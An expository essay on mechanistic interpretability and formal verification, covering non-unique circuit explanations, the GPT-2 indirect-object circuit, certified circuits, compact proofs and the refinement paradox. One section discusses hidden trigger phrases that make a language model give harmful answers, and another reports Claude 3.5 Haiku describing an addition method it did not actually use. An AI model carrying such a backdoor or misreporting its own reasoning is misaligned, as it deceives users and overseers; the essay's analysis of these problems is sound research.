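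These alarming counts include many accounts that hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list the results for one XOR network. Of 56 formulas, four passed the algorithm-first search. One is "either, and not both", which is A1. Another is "not (both or neither)", which uses the same units as A1 but swaps the labels 0 and 1, so that a unit read as "either" becomes "neither". The other two add redundant steps. In all four formulas, the first hidden layer computes "or" and "and", up to relabelling, and none of the four resembles A2. The accounts that passed the interventions therefore give largely the same explanation of how this network computes XOR.

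The circuit-first search produced more serious conflicts. For one circuit in the same network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations. In half of them, one first-layer unit computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither", while in the other half the roles are reversed. The listed thresholds show that each unit has one range of activations for two 1s in the input, another for a single 1 and a third for none, so the researcher can put the cut-off between 0 and 1 in either gap. The units in effect count the 1s, as t does in A3. The search couldn't find this simpler description because it allowed only two values for each variable.

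Some of the 24 interpretations differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of values that never occurs. The original XOR network allows the same ambiguity. Let A4 compute p = (x or y) and q = (x and y), like A1, but return 1 if p and q differ. A1 and A4 disagree only when p is 0 and q is 1, which no input produces.

Large networks cannot be searched exhaustively, but there is evidence of the same problem in them. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of an image network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures but the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, finds that its alternative circuits are not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of certain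 groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. A circuit may therefore be unique for one prompt but not for another in the same model.

### Judging accounts by their use

One response is to accept several accounts and ask what each is good for. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

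This works well for A1 and A3. A1 is better for predicting what happens if someone fixes h2 at 0, which A3 can't predict if t depends on both hidden units. A3 is better for noisy inputs. The network's output depends only on x + y and counts as 1 exactly when this sum is between 0.5 and 1.5. If we loosen A3 to "return 1 if t is between 0.5 and 1.5", it is correct for any two numbers, whereas A1 is defined only for bits. We don't need to choose between them, because t equals p + q when the inputs are bits.

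Judging accounts by their usefulness works less well when they give conflicting advice. Someone who wants to disable the unit that detects "both" would choose a different unit depending on which of the 24 interpretations they had read. At most one choice has the intended effect, so they would still need to find out which account is right.

### Choosing the simplest account

Another response is to add simplicity as a criterion. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since rejecting an explanation for having one more component seems arbitrary. In their experiments, sparsity didn't single out one account either.

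Whether A1 or A3 is simpler depends on which operations count as basic. If addition is a single step, A3 is simpler, because it needs only one addition and one comparison. If only logic gates are allowed, A1 is simpler, because adding two bits produces a carry, which is "x and y", and a final digit, which is XOR itself. A3 would therefore have to compute XOR to compute XOR. Description length has the same weakness.

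A preference for simplicity still rules out the two formulas with redundant steps, and it favours "counts the 1s" over two conflicting descriptions in terms of gates.

### Requiring agreement under more interventions

Méloux and colleagues also suggest moving closer to full causal abstraction, which would require an account to cover all the network's states and justify leaving out any component. This rules out the version of A3 that reads t from h1 alone, because h2 also affects the output. It also rules out A4. If we put h2 from the run on 11 into the run on 00, then p is 0 and q is 1, so A4 returns 1, but the network outputs −2, which counts as 0, as A1 predicts.

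Interventions seem to settle the conflict between the 24 interpretations as well. For the same network, the algorithm-first search accepts only one of the two first-layer units as the place where "both" is computed. (That search tests the whole network rather than the single circuit, so the comparison isn't exact.)

A1 covers more of the swaps than the version of A3 that uses both hidden units, which is a reason to prefer A1, but the swaps don't refute either account. No intervention can distinguish A1 from its relabelled version, "not (both or neither)", because every change to one corresponds to a change to the other. This seems harmless, since nobody would act differently depending on which they believed.

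The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that more interventions help only if researchers restrict the map between algorithm and network. The kind of intervention also matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with ones from other inputs. Most accounts of large networks are also incomplete, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* objects that causal abstraction's all-or-nothing standard makes partial explanations hard to compare.

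Accounts that differ on only a few rare interventions may also take too much testing to tell apart. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, the amount of testing needed to certify a claim by intervention followed an inverse-square law, so halving the gap that the test has to detect requires about four times as much testing.

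## Circuits and the connections they leave out

Researchers usually draw a circuit as boxes and arrows, like a software architecture, so it is again unclear whether a missing arrow rules out a connection between two components or allows one.

If leaving a part out of a circuit leaves open whether that part affects the behaviour, the circuit is only a claim that the parts it includes are enough to produce the behaviour. If leaving a part out means that it has no effect, the completeness assumption applies, with the circuit as the higher-level description and the network as the lower-level one. If a component outside the circuit does affect the behaviour, the network then adds a fact, because "this component affects the behaviour" can be stated in the circuit's vocabulary. Unlike the XOR specification, a circuit has terms for what is inside the network, so the strict criterion can rule out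 some circuits.

Someone who plans to switch off a behaviour by disabling a circuit is relying on the circuit to leave out nothing that matters.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

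Their circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads (S is the subject, John) use this signal to turn the next group's attention away from John.
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two smaller classes provide a second way to detect the repetition. Another class, the negative name movers, lowers the score of the correct name. The last class consists of backup heads.

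Wang and colleagues found the connections by replacing a head's output along a chosen path with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference changed a lot, the path mattered. They ran the circuit alone by fixing every head outside it at its average output on such sentences. An omitted head therefore still contributes anything that stays constant, such as the information that a name should come next. Omitting it from the circuit implies only that its response to the particular names doesn't matter.

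The circuit also omits the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), in this case because the experiments left them running. Disabling any single MLP did little harm, except in the first layer, but disabling all the later ones together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. If the diagram covers only attention heads, leaving out the MLPs implies nothing about whether the task needs them, just as a dataflow diagram implies nothing about memory locations. But a reader who takes the diagram to cover the whole network would wrongly conclude that the task doesn't need the MLPs.

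### Three tests and the backup heads

Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. C∖K means the circuit without a set K of its parts, and M∖K means the model without the same parts. Wang and colleagues applied three tests:

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit fidelity | The gap between F(M) and F(C) | 0.46, or 13% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | The gap between F(M∖K) and F(C∖K), for every K | Small for random sets and whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a targeted search |
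| Minimality | How much removing each part changes F, once some suitable K is gone | At least 1% of 3.56 for every part |

"Completeness" here is a property of a circuit and differs from the completeness of a theory. The minimality and completeness tests correspond roughly to the two conditions for faithful refinement. Minimality tests whether everything in the diagram matters in the network, and completeness tests whether anything outside the diagram does. Circuit fidelity is the special case of completeness where K is empty.

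That special case can miss a lot. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. A diagram of just one circuit has perfect fidelity, but it wrongly predicts that the model will fail if we remove that circuit. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers in GPT-2 at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They selected eight of these as backup heads. They suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy.

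A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, whereas the full circuit was off by 0.46. Fidelity alone would therefore have favoured the wrong circuit. It became clear how much the simpler circuit lacked only when further heads were removed.

Whether the backup heads are an added fact depends on what the diagram is meant to describe. It can leave them out if it covers only ordinary runs, since they normally contribute little, but it has to include them if it also covers what happens after a part is removed.

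The full circuit fails the hardest test even though it includes the backup heads. A search that built K one part at a time found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Only heads outside the circuit can account for this gap, so the circuit leaves out heads that matter, although it does fairly well at identifying which heads are enough. Checking every set to rule out a larger gap is infeasible, since 26 heads alone have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets.

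### The residual stream as a shared variable

Transformer components communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. In the SRI group's translation, two components are connected if one writes a variable and the other reads it. By that standard, every head is connected to every head in a later layer, which makes 9,504 connections in GPT-2 small. No useful circuit includes them all, so a connection has to mean that one head's output changes what another head does by more than some threshold.

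Combining circuits is also risky because two circuits in the same transformer always share the stream. The SRI group's rule for combining architectures allows them to share components but not the variables that implement separate channels, because sharing those variables could create unintended flows like the one from A to C.

A small constructed example shows how this can go wrong. The stream holds two numbers. In the first circuit, a writer adds (1, 0) when it is on, and a reader responds if the first number is above 0.5. In the second, a writer adds (0.6, 0.8) when it is on, and a reader responds if 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second is above 0.5.

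| Writers that are on | Stream | Value at reader 1 | Value at reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Writer 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Writer 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Suppose researchers test the first circuit with writer 2 held at its average, halfway between off and on. Writer 2 then adds a constant 0.3 to reader 1's input, which totals 0.3 when writer 1 is off and 1.3 when it is on, so the circuit passes. The second circuit passes the same test. But when both writers run normally, turning on either one alone also triggers the other's reader, and neither diagram includes these cross-connections.

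If writer 2 added (0, 1) instead, and reader 2 read only the second number, the circuits wouldn't interact. This is the SRI group's idea of splitting a variable into separate fields. A transformer can't always separate circuits this way, because a stream of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 small, has at most 768 perpendicular directions. Layer normalisation also makes perpendicular directions interact, because it rescales the whole stream before a component reads it.

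Some evidence suggests that this kind of mixing is common. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examines a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using a crosscoder, which describes the activations in many layers with one set of features. At a typical MLP neuron, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total contribution. Penalising mixing while training the crosscoder raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, so part of the mixing came from the choice of features rather than from the model. These results concern features that meet at a neuron, and don't show that two published circuits interfere with each other.

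### Agreement between sampled inputs

A claim that nothing outside the circuit matters also has to specify which inputs it covers. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates in which only the subject's name appears twice. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names were repeated, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When they inserted an extra mention of the subject, John, instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. The circuit helped them predict this weakness, although they concede that someone could have found it without it. On the new sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behaviour the original analysis doesn't cover.

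Even the model's success rate depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on the same task. The 99.3% above required only that the model rank the right name above the other one.

A circuit can also fail on inputs very close to the ones researchers tested it on. For example, the original XOR network outputs h1 − 2·h2, and a circuit that keeps h1 and fixes h2 at 0 agrees with it exactly on 00, 01 and 10. At (0.1, 1.1), which is within 0.1 of 01 in each coordinate, h1 is 1.2 and h2 is 0.2, so the network outputs 0.8 and the circuit outputs 1.2.

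In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits that provably avoid such failures. Their first guarantee requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε. In the XOR example with ε = 0.1, the largest gap between the two outputs around 01 is 0.4, so the guarantee holds for δ = 0.5 and fails for δ = 0.3.

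To check it, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's outputs, then tries to prove that the two outputs can't differ by more than δ anywhere in the region.

The second guarantee is that, within a stated range, the omitted parts cannot change the output by more than δ. Researchers usually fix these parts at zero or at an average, but the circuit may depend on that choice. Hadad and colleagues instead let them take any values the network itself could give them on inputs from a region, while the circuit's own input stays the same. In the XOR circuit on input 01, taking h2 from inputs within 0.1 of 01 can lower the output from 1 to 0.6. Taking it from 11 lowers the output to −1. This guarantee comes closest to what a missing arrow should mean on the strict reading.

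### What certification costs

Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components one at a time, removing each if the circuit still passes the check. In the baseline, the circuit only has to match the network on a batch of three inputs. In the certified version, it has to match across a region around each of them. These are the results for the first guarantee:

| Task | Components | Baseline circuits that hold across the region | Average size, baseline | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
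|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The paper gives 31 neurons for the first network, but the network's layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34, which also fits the paper's percentages. The baseline takes less than a second. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by fixing omitted parts at zero or at their average met the second guarantee across the region.

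All the certified circuits necessarily pass the final evaluation, because it repeats the check that the search enforced. The more informative result is that certification adds at most about three components on average. The baseline is weak because it never tests a perturbed image. Sampling points from the region during the baseline's search would probably narrow the difference, though it wouldn't prove anything about the points not sampled.

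The results also depend on how closely a circuit must agree with the network. If the digit circuits only have to preserve half of the winning class's original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the baseline circuits hold instead of 19.2%.

Wider regions require larger circuits. Increasing ε from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of the digit network's certified circuits from 14.5 to 28.8 of its 34 neurons. For the runway network, circuits at ε = 0.01 kept 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit that covers enough inputs may therefore be almost as large as the network and not much simpler.

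These networks are tiny next to language models, and verifiers still work poorly on transformers. Ladner and Althoff can certify stand-in networks for GPT-2 only one layer at a time, with a separate region of activations for each layer, because the verifier can't yet propagate a region from the input through the whole model. The stand-ins match GPT-2 less closely in later layers. Training one stand-in for verification cut its certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when words were swapped for synonyms.

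Other researchers narrow the claim or change the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most of it, over a bounded region. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks at the scale of GPT-2, on 1,280 listed prompts. To make this possible, the researchers removed the model's normalisation and replaced some attention heads with programs. The proof therefore applies to the altered model, and extending it to the original would require a separate argument.

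### Small circuits and omitted influences

Researchers usually prefer smaller circuits, but "as small as possible" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four with a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and returns the XOR of six parts:

- v1 is x₂.
- v2 and v3 are both x₁.
- v4 and v5 are both x₁ XOR x₂.
- v6 is always 0.

The second and third cancel, as do the fourth and fifth, so the network returns x₂. A circuit is valid if the XOR of its parts is also x₂.

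| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part that can't be removed alone | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | No part can be removed alone | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | No part or group of parts can be removed | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No valid circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

(The paper's quasi-minimal example is v1 to v5, but that circuit is locally minimal too, since removing any one of the five changes the answer.)

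If the parts a circuit leaves out are supposed not to matter, the circuit that best describes this network contains exactly v1 to v5. Disabling any of these in the full network changes the answer, and disabling v6 never does. This circuit is far from the smallest valid one, which contains only v1. The smallest circuit omits v2, but disabling v2 in the full network changes the answer from x₂ to x₁ XOR x₂. The circuit with v2 and v4 has the same problem because it omits v1, and disabling v1 makes the network always return 0.

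Wang and colleagues' completeness test doesn't detect the problem here. If we remove v2 from both the network and the circuit containing v2 and v4, both return x₁ XOR x₂. In general, two equal XOR sums stay equal when we remove the same parts from both. The test removes only parts that the circuit lists, so it can miss omitted parts that cancel one another. To detect these, one also has to disable the omitted parts separately. Minimality conflicts with the completeness assumption because a smaller circuit is easier to read but more likely to leave out something that matters.

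The toy network also shows why searching for small circuits is hard. The circuit with v1 is valid, the one with v1 and v2 isn't, and adding v3 makes it valid again. A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at the circuit with all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never makes a valid circuit invalid. Their two guarantees together ensure that this holds if the region for omitted parts includes the region for inputs, and if values that the network reaches on different inputs can also occur together. The second requirement is demanding, and the original XOR network fails it because h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 each occur on some input but never on the same one.

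Researchers have looked for the smallest circuit by finding sets of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Any valid circuit must contain at least one component from each set, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest collection of components that does. Some of the circuits they found were that size, which makes them the smallest possible.

### Proofs that use a mechanistic account

A mechanistic account can also help to prove that a network performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, and they investigated whether understanding the model allows a shorter proof.

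Their account is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this account, and estimated a proof's length by the arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
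|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on the numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step explained below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers.

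Whatever the account doesn't explain makes a proof harder. Wang and colleagues replace omitted parts with an average, but a proof has to allow for the values that would lower accuracy the most. For example, the models' attention depends slightly on the order of the numbers. Setting this dependence to zero changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%, so it would seem negligible in an experiment, but a proof still has to show that it can't do harm.

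Better understanding of the network makes the guarantee tighter. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, 10y and −10y, where y is 0 or 1. The sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each term separately uses y = 0 in the first and y = 1 in the second, so it guarantees only that the sum is at least −10. The averaging step moves the part of the second term that depends on y into the first before looking for the worst case, which gives the correct answer, 0. This helps only if somebody knows that the second term depends mainly on y.

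Small unexplained errors can still ruin a proof when they combine. In these models, the matrix that determines how much attention each number receives is close to a very simple matrix. This attention matrix is a product of several others, each of which also has a simple approximation with a small error. But when Gross and colleagues assumed that these errors combined in the worst way, their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Multiplying out the matrices would give the real error, but the short proof was meant to avoid that computation.

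*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives a formula for how such errors grow from layer to layer. If a layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor K, and the account of that layer adds an error of at most η, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + η.

With η = 0.01 and no error at the start, the limits are:

| K | After 1 layer | After 4 layers | After 12 layers |
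|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 40.95 |

The paper uses this formula to outline how a crosscoder could produce proofs without a person writing one for each model. The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not yet for a whole model.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. Some evidence supports this. In the study by Gross and colleagues, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that fitted the account more closely. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also cites work by Wu and others on networks that multiply permutations and similar objects, in which a more detailed account gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. But as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out, compact proofs and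 certified circuits guarantee behaviour without identifying a unique correct circuit, and both still work only on small models.

### Recording the exceptions

Few accounts of trained networks are exact, so a relation between levels that permits stated exceptions would help. Formal methods has one, called retrenchment. *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) explains it with a store of numbers. The abstract version is a bag of any size, and the detailed version is a queue that holds ten items and ignores new ones when full.

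Suppose the queue and the bag both contain ten items and a user adds another. The queue still has ten and the bag now has eleven. Refinement requires the step to lead to corresponding states, and here it doesn't. Yet an engineer may consider such a queue a reasonable way to build the store.

Retrenchment adds two relations to the condition. The "within" relation P limits the cases it covers, and the "concedes" relation C states what may be true when correspondence fails. Let G(u, v) mean that abstract state u corresponds to detailed state v. Leaving out inputs and outputs, the condition is:

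If G(u, v) and P(u, v) hold and the detailed system goes from v to v′, then the abstract system can go from u to some u′ such that G(u′, v′) or C(u′, v′, u, v) holds.

For the full queue, C could be "the queue had ten items and hasn't changed, while the bag has gained one". If P always holds and C never does, the condition is essentially the same as refinement's.

The condition applies only when the states correspond. After an exception they no longer do, so it doesn't cover the next step. A queue that has ignored one item may later return different items than the bag does, and the retrenchment doesn't limit how different. Banach and colleagues accept this because they use retrenchment to describe openly how the two systems differ, not to guarantee that a user can't tell them apart.

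Claims about circuits fit this form quite well. For a certified digit circuit, P is "the image is within 0.01 of one of these three", and C is "the scores for the right digit differ by at most 2". For the indirect-object circuit, P would include the 15 templates, and C could record that other heads take over when the name movers are disabled. The circuit still wouldn't be a faithful description, because the unlisted heads matter, but a reader would know not to treat them as absent. The concession C has to be narrow, because every circuit passes if C allows all possible differences.

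Exceptions also accumulate across levels. Suppose a researcher simplifies a network to a circuit, the circuit to a smaller one, and that to an algorithm. On some input, the network scores the right answer 3 points above the next-best answer. If the three simplifications can change this lead by up to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 points, none of them can reverse it alone, but together they can change it by up to 3.1 points, so the algorithm might give a different answer.

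The range of inputs shrinks in a similar way when claims are combined. If each of three claims covers 90% of inputs, all three might hold at once on only 70%. And if the network breaks its specification on 1% of inputs, a circuit differs from the network on 2%, and an algorithm differs from the circuit on 3%, the algorithm might break the specification on as many as 6%.

That last figure applies only if the three sets of failures don't overlap. If every failure falls within the same 3% of inputs, the algorithm breaks the specification on at most 3% of them. A reader can tell which is the case if the three concessions list the failing inputs, but not from the three error rates alone.

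## What an input-output specification cannot say

A list of the inputs on which an algorithm fails is still a statement about outputs. Much of a mechanistic account concerns other things, such as what a layer stores or how many operations a computation takes. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, call a property extensional if it depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, and intensional otherwise. They consider refinement extensional by nature because it treats programs as black boxes. Two correct sorting programs therefore count as equal, however much time and memory each uses.

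### Testing a claim with two equivalent systems

We can show that a claim is intensional by finding two systems that give the same outputs on every input even though the claim is true of only one, as in the earlier argument about swapping h2. If no such pair exists for a claim about an XOR network, the claim depends only on the network's input-output table, and we can state it by listing the tables for which it is true.

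Claims about a network's size or the amount of computation it uses are intensional by this test. Grosse's general recipe gives an XOR network with four hidden units, while the original has two, but both have the same input-output table. Claims about stored information are also intensional, since the last step receives different values for 01 and 10 in the four-unit network but the same values in the original.

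The result depends on what counts as an output. If users can measure how long a program takes, a specification can include that time as a second output, which makes claims about running time extensional.

Intermediate states can matter to users as well. Jaeger and Hardin describe an airlock whose two doors must never be open together. In B, the formal method they use, this requirement has to hold before and after each operation but not during it. A malicious developer could therefore write an operation that opens the first door and, under some hidden condition, also opens the second for a while before locking it again. The operation would pass the proof even though people using the airlock would find it unacceptable. Similarly, a specification that mentions only a language model's final answer doesn't restrict the text the model writes before it.

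### The refinement paradox

A specification can also allow a program to leak a secret through its outputs alone. Suppose a specification lets a program return either true or false on each call. Jaeger and Hardin refine it with a program that stores a private key as a number. On each call, the program returns true if the stored number is even and false if it is odd, then halves the number and drops any remainder. If the key is 13, the stored number goes from 13 to 6, 3 and 1, so the answers are false, true, false, false. Anyone who knows the rule can read these as the binary digits of 13, lowest first. The program is still a correct refinement, because the specification allows each answer.

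This is the refinement paradox, in which a correct refinement can reveal a secret that the specification seems to protect. In a more realistic example, the specification requires a login system to list its accounts but doesn't fix their order. A malicious developer makes the system list them in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a chosen guess, and in descending order otherwise. If there are at least two accounts, each request reveals whether the password comes before the guess, so 20 requests are enough to identify one password out of a million.

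Specifying the order would close this channel, because a specification that fixes every output leaves the program no choice of output in which to hide a message. Jaeger and Hardin consider this impractical as a general solution. Fixing the outputs also constrains only those the specification mentions. Their next malicious program returns exactly the required list but waits 10 or 20 units of time, depending on the password.

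They suggest that "paradox" may be too strong, because refinement was never meant to preserve conditions on how a program produces its results.

Would the stricter criterion help? Take a program that receives a secret bit and returns a bit, with a specification that allows either output. There are four deterministic programs:

| Program | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 | Reveals the secret |
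|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Opposite | 1 | 0 | Yes |

All four refine the specification, but none is a faithful refinement, because each fixes outputs that the specification leaves open. Requiring faithfulness therefore rules out the two harmless programs as well as the two leaks. Separating the leaks from the harmless programs takes a requirement that the output be the same for both values of the secret.

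### Requirements that compare runs

No single run can violate that requirement. If the secret is 1 and the output is 1, the program may be leaking the secret or it may always return 1. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes such requirements from trace properties, which each run satisfies or violates by itself, as in Lamport's definition of a behavioural property. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Formally, it is a set of sets of runs, one set for each system it accepts.

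Limits on averages are also hyperproperties. One can't judge a system's mean response time from one run, because a slow response may be acceptable if most others are fast. Similarly, if a network must be right on at least 99% of inputs, whether one mistake is acceptable depends on how many others it makes.

Clarkson and Schneider explain the refinement paradox with a system that, on each run, outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the system meets the requirement that its possible outputs not depend on the secret. A refinement can remove every run except those in which the system outputs the secret, and the refined system then violates the requirement.

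Refinement is guaranteed to preserve a hyperproperty exactly when every subset of an acceptable set of runs is also acceptable. Compare two ways to demand secrecy:

- "Any two runs that look the same to the public at the start look the same throughout." Removing runs can't break this, because every pair that remains was already in the larger set.
- "For any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other." Removing the third run breaks this.

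So the paradox affects only some requirements that compare runs. An engineer who chooses the first formulation can refine the system as usual, but has to give up any random choice that the public could observe.

Checking the first kind of requirement needs only two runs at a time. One method joins two copies of the program, gives them the same public inputs and possibly different secrets, and tries to prove that their public outputs agree. Hadad and colleagues joined a network to its circuit for much the same reason. Formulas in standard temporal logics can refer to only one run at a time, so Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and colleagues (2014) proposed HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, whose formulas can refer to several at once.

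We can already express such comparisons in the language of H₄, because it describes the whole XOR table. For example, "swapping the two input bits never changes the output" is a claim about pairs of runs. A list of acceptable input-output pairs can't require this symmetry unless it also fixes the outputs.

However, whether a specification can express a claim about the inside of a network depends on its vocabulary, not on how many runs it compares. The two XOR networks have the same set of input-output runs, so they satisfy the same hyperproperties of inputs and outputs. Clarkson and Schneider leave open what a state contains. If it includes the hidden units, even a condition on single runs can mention h2.

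Leaks of training data are a borderline case. Suppose a language model outputs a private phone number. To decide whether the number came from the training data, we would have to know what the model would have output if it had been trained without that number. This compares two networks, so a specification of one network's outputs can't express it. The comparison becomes extensional if we treat training as part of the system and the training data as an input.

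### Trigger inputs

A language model might answer normally unless its input contains a particular phrase, in which case it gives a harmful answer. The input and the answer form an input-output pair, so this behaviour is an extensional fact, however hard it is to discover. If the phrase can be any ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, far too many to test.

A specification can fail to rule out a harmful trigger if it leaves the output for some input undefined. Jaeger and Hardin give the example of a function that returns the first item of a list. Its specification doesn't define the output for an empty list, so a malicious developer can make the function return a secret in that case. The function still refines its specification, because the trigger only adds behaviour that the specification left open. A harmful trigger would break ordinary refinement if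 the specification fixed the output for every input.

A researcher may find the trigger phrase by studying the weights, without ever running the network on it. This doesn't make the fact intensional, because how someone discovers a fact doesn't change what it is about.

### How a language model adds

Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* on its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. Among other things, it describes how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph shows two parallel paths:

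- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. A lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone, but 95 is the only number that ends in 5 and is within 5 of 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation had the same kinds of features as before. Anthropic's researchers attribute the difference to training, in which the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data and separately learns its way of adding.

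The schoolbook method and the two-path method give the same sums for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, provided neither makes a mistake. The claim that the model uses two paths therefore adds structure that no specification of addition contains. Mistakes could provide some evidence of which method the model uses, but both methods can produce the same mistake. For example, an answer of 85 instead of 95 could come from an estimate that is too low by ten or from forgetting to carry the 1.

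The model's explanation is an output, so a specification can require or forbid its words, but can't require them to be true. A second model could really carry the 1 and still give the same answers and explanations as Claude 3.5 Haiku on every input. Both models would satisfy the same input-output specifications, but only the second would describe its method correctly. A behavioural specification can at most test whether the model's other answers are what they would be if its description were true.

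Interventions support the account of the last-digit path. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the publication year in a citation. In one case, the volume number was 36 and the year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the right year was 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as the account implies. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output but changed the prediction through later features. These attribution graphs, like others, can leave out part of the mechanism.

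### Other accounts of addition

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had earlier reported a similar split, in which MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the sum, while attention layers mainly do modular addition, such as working out whether the sum is even. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, for the kinds of features Anthropic had reported. It found individual neurons that track the sum's last digit, its tens digit, or remainders, such as whether the sum is odd.

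In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose instead that separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. To test this, they ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of the "units" neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the proposal is right, the answer should become 573.

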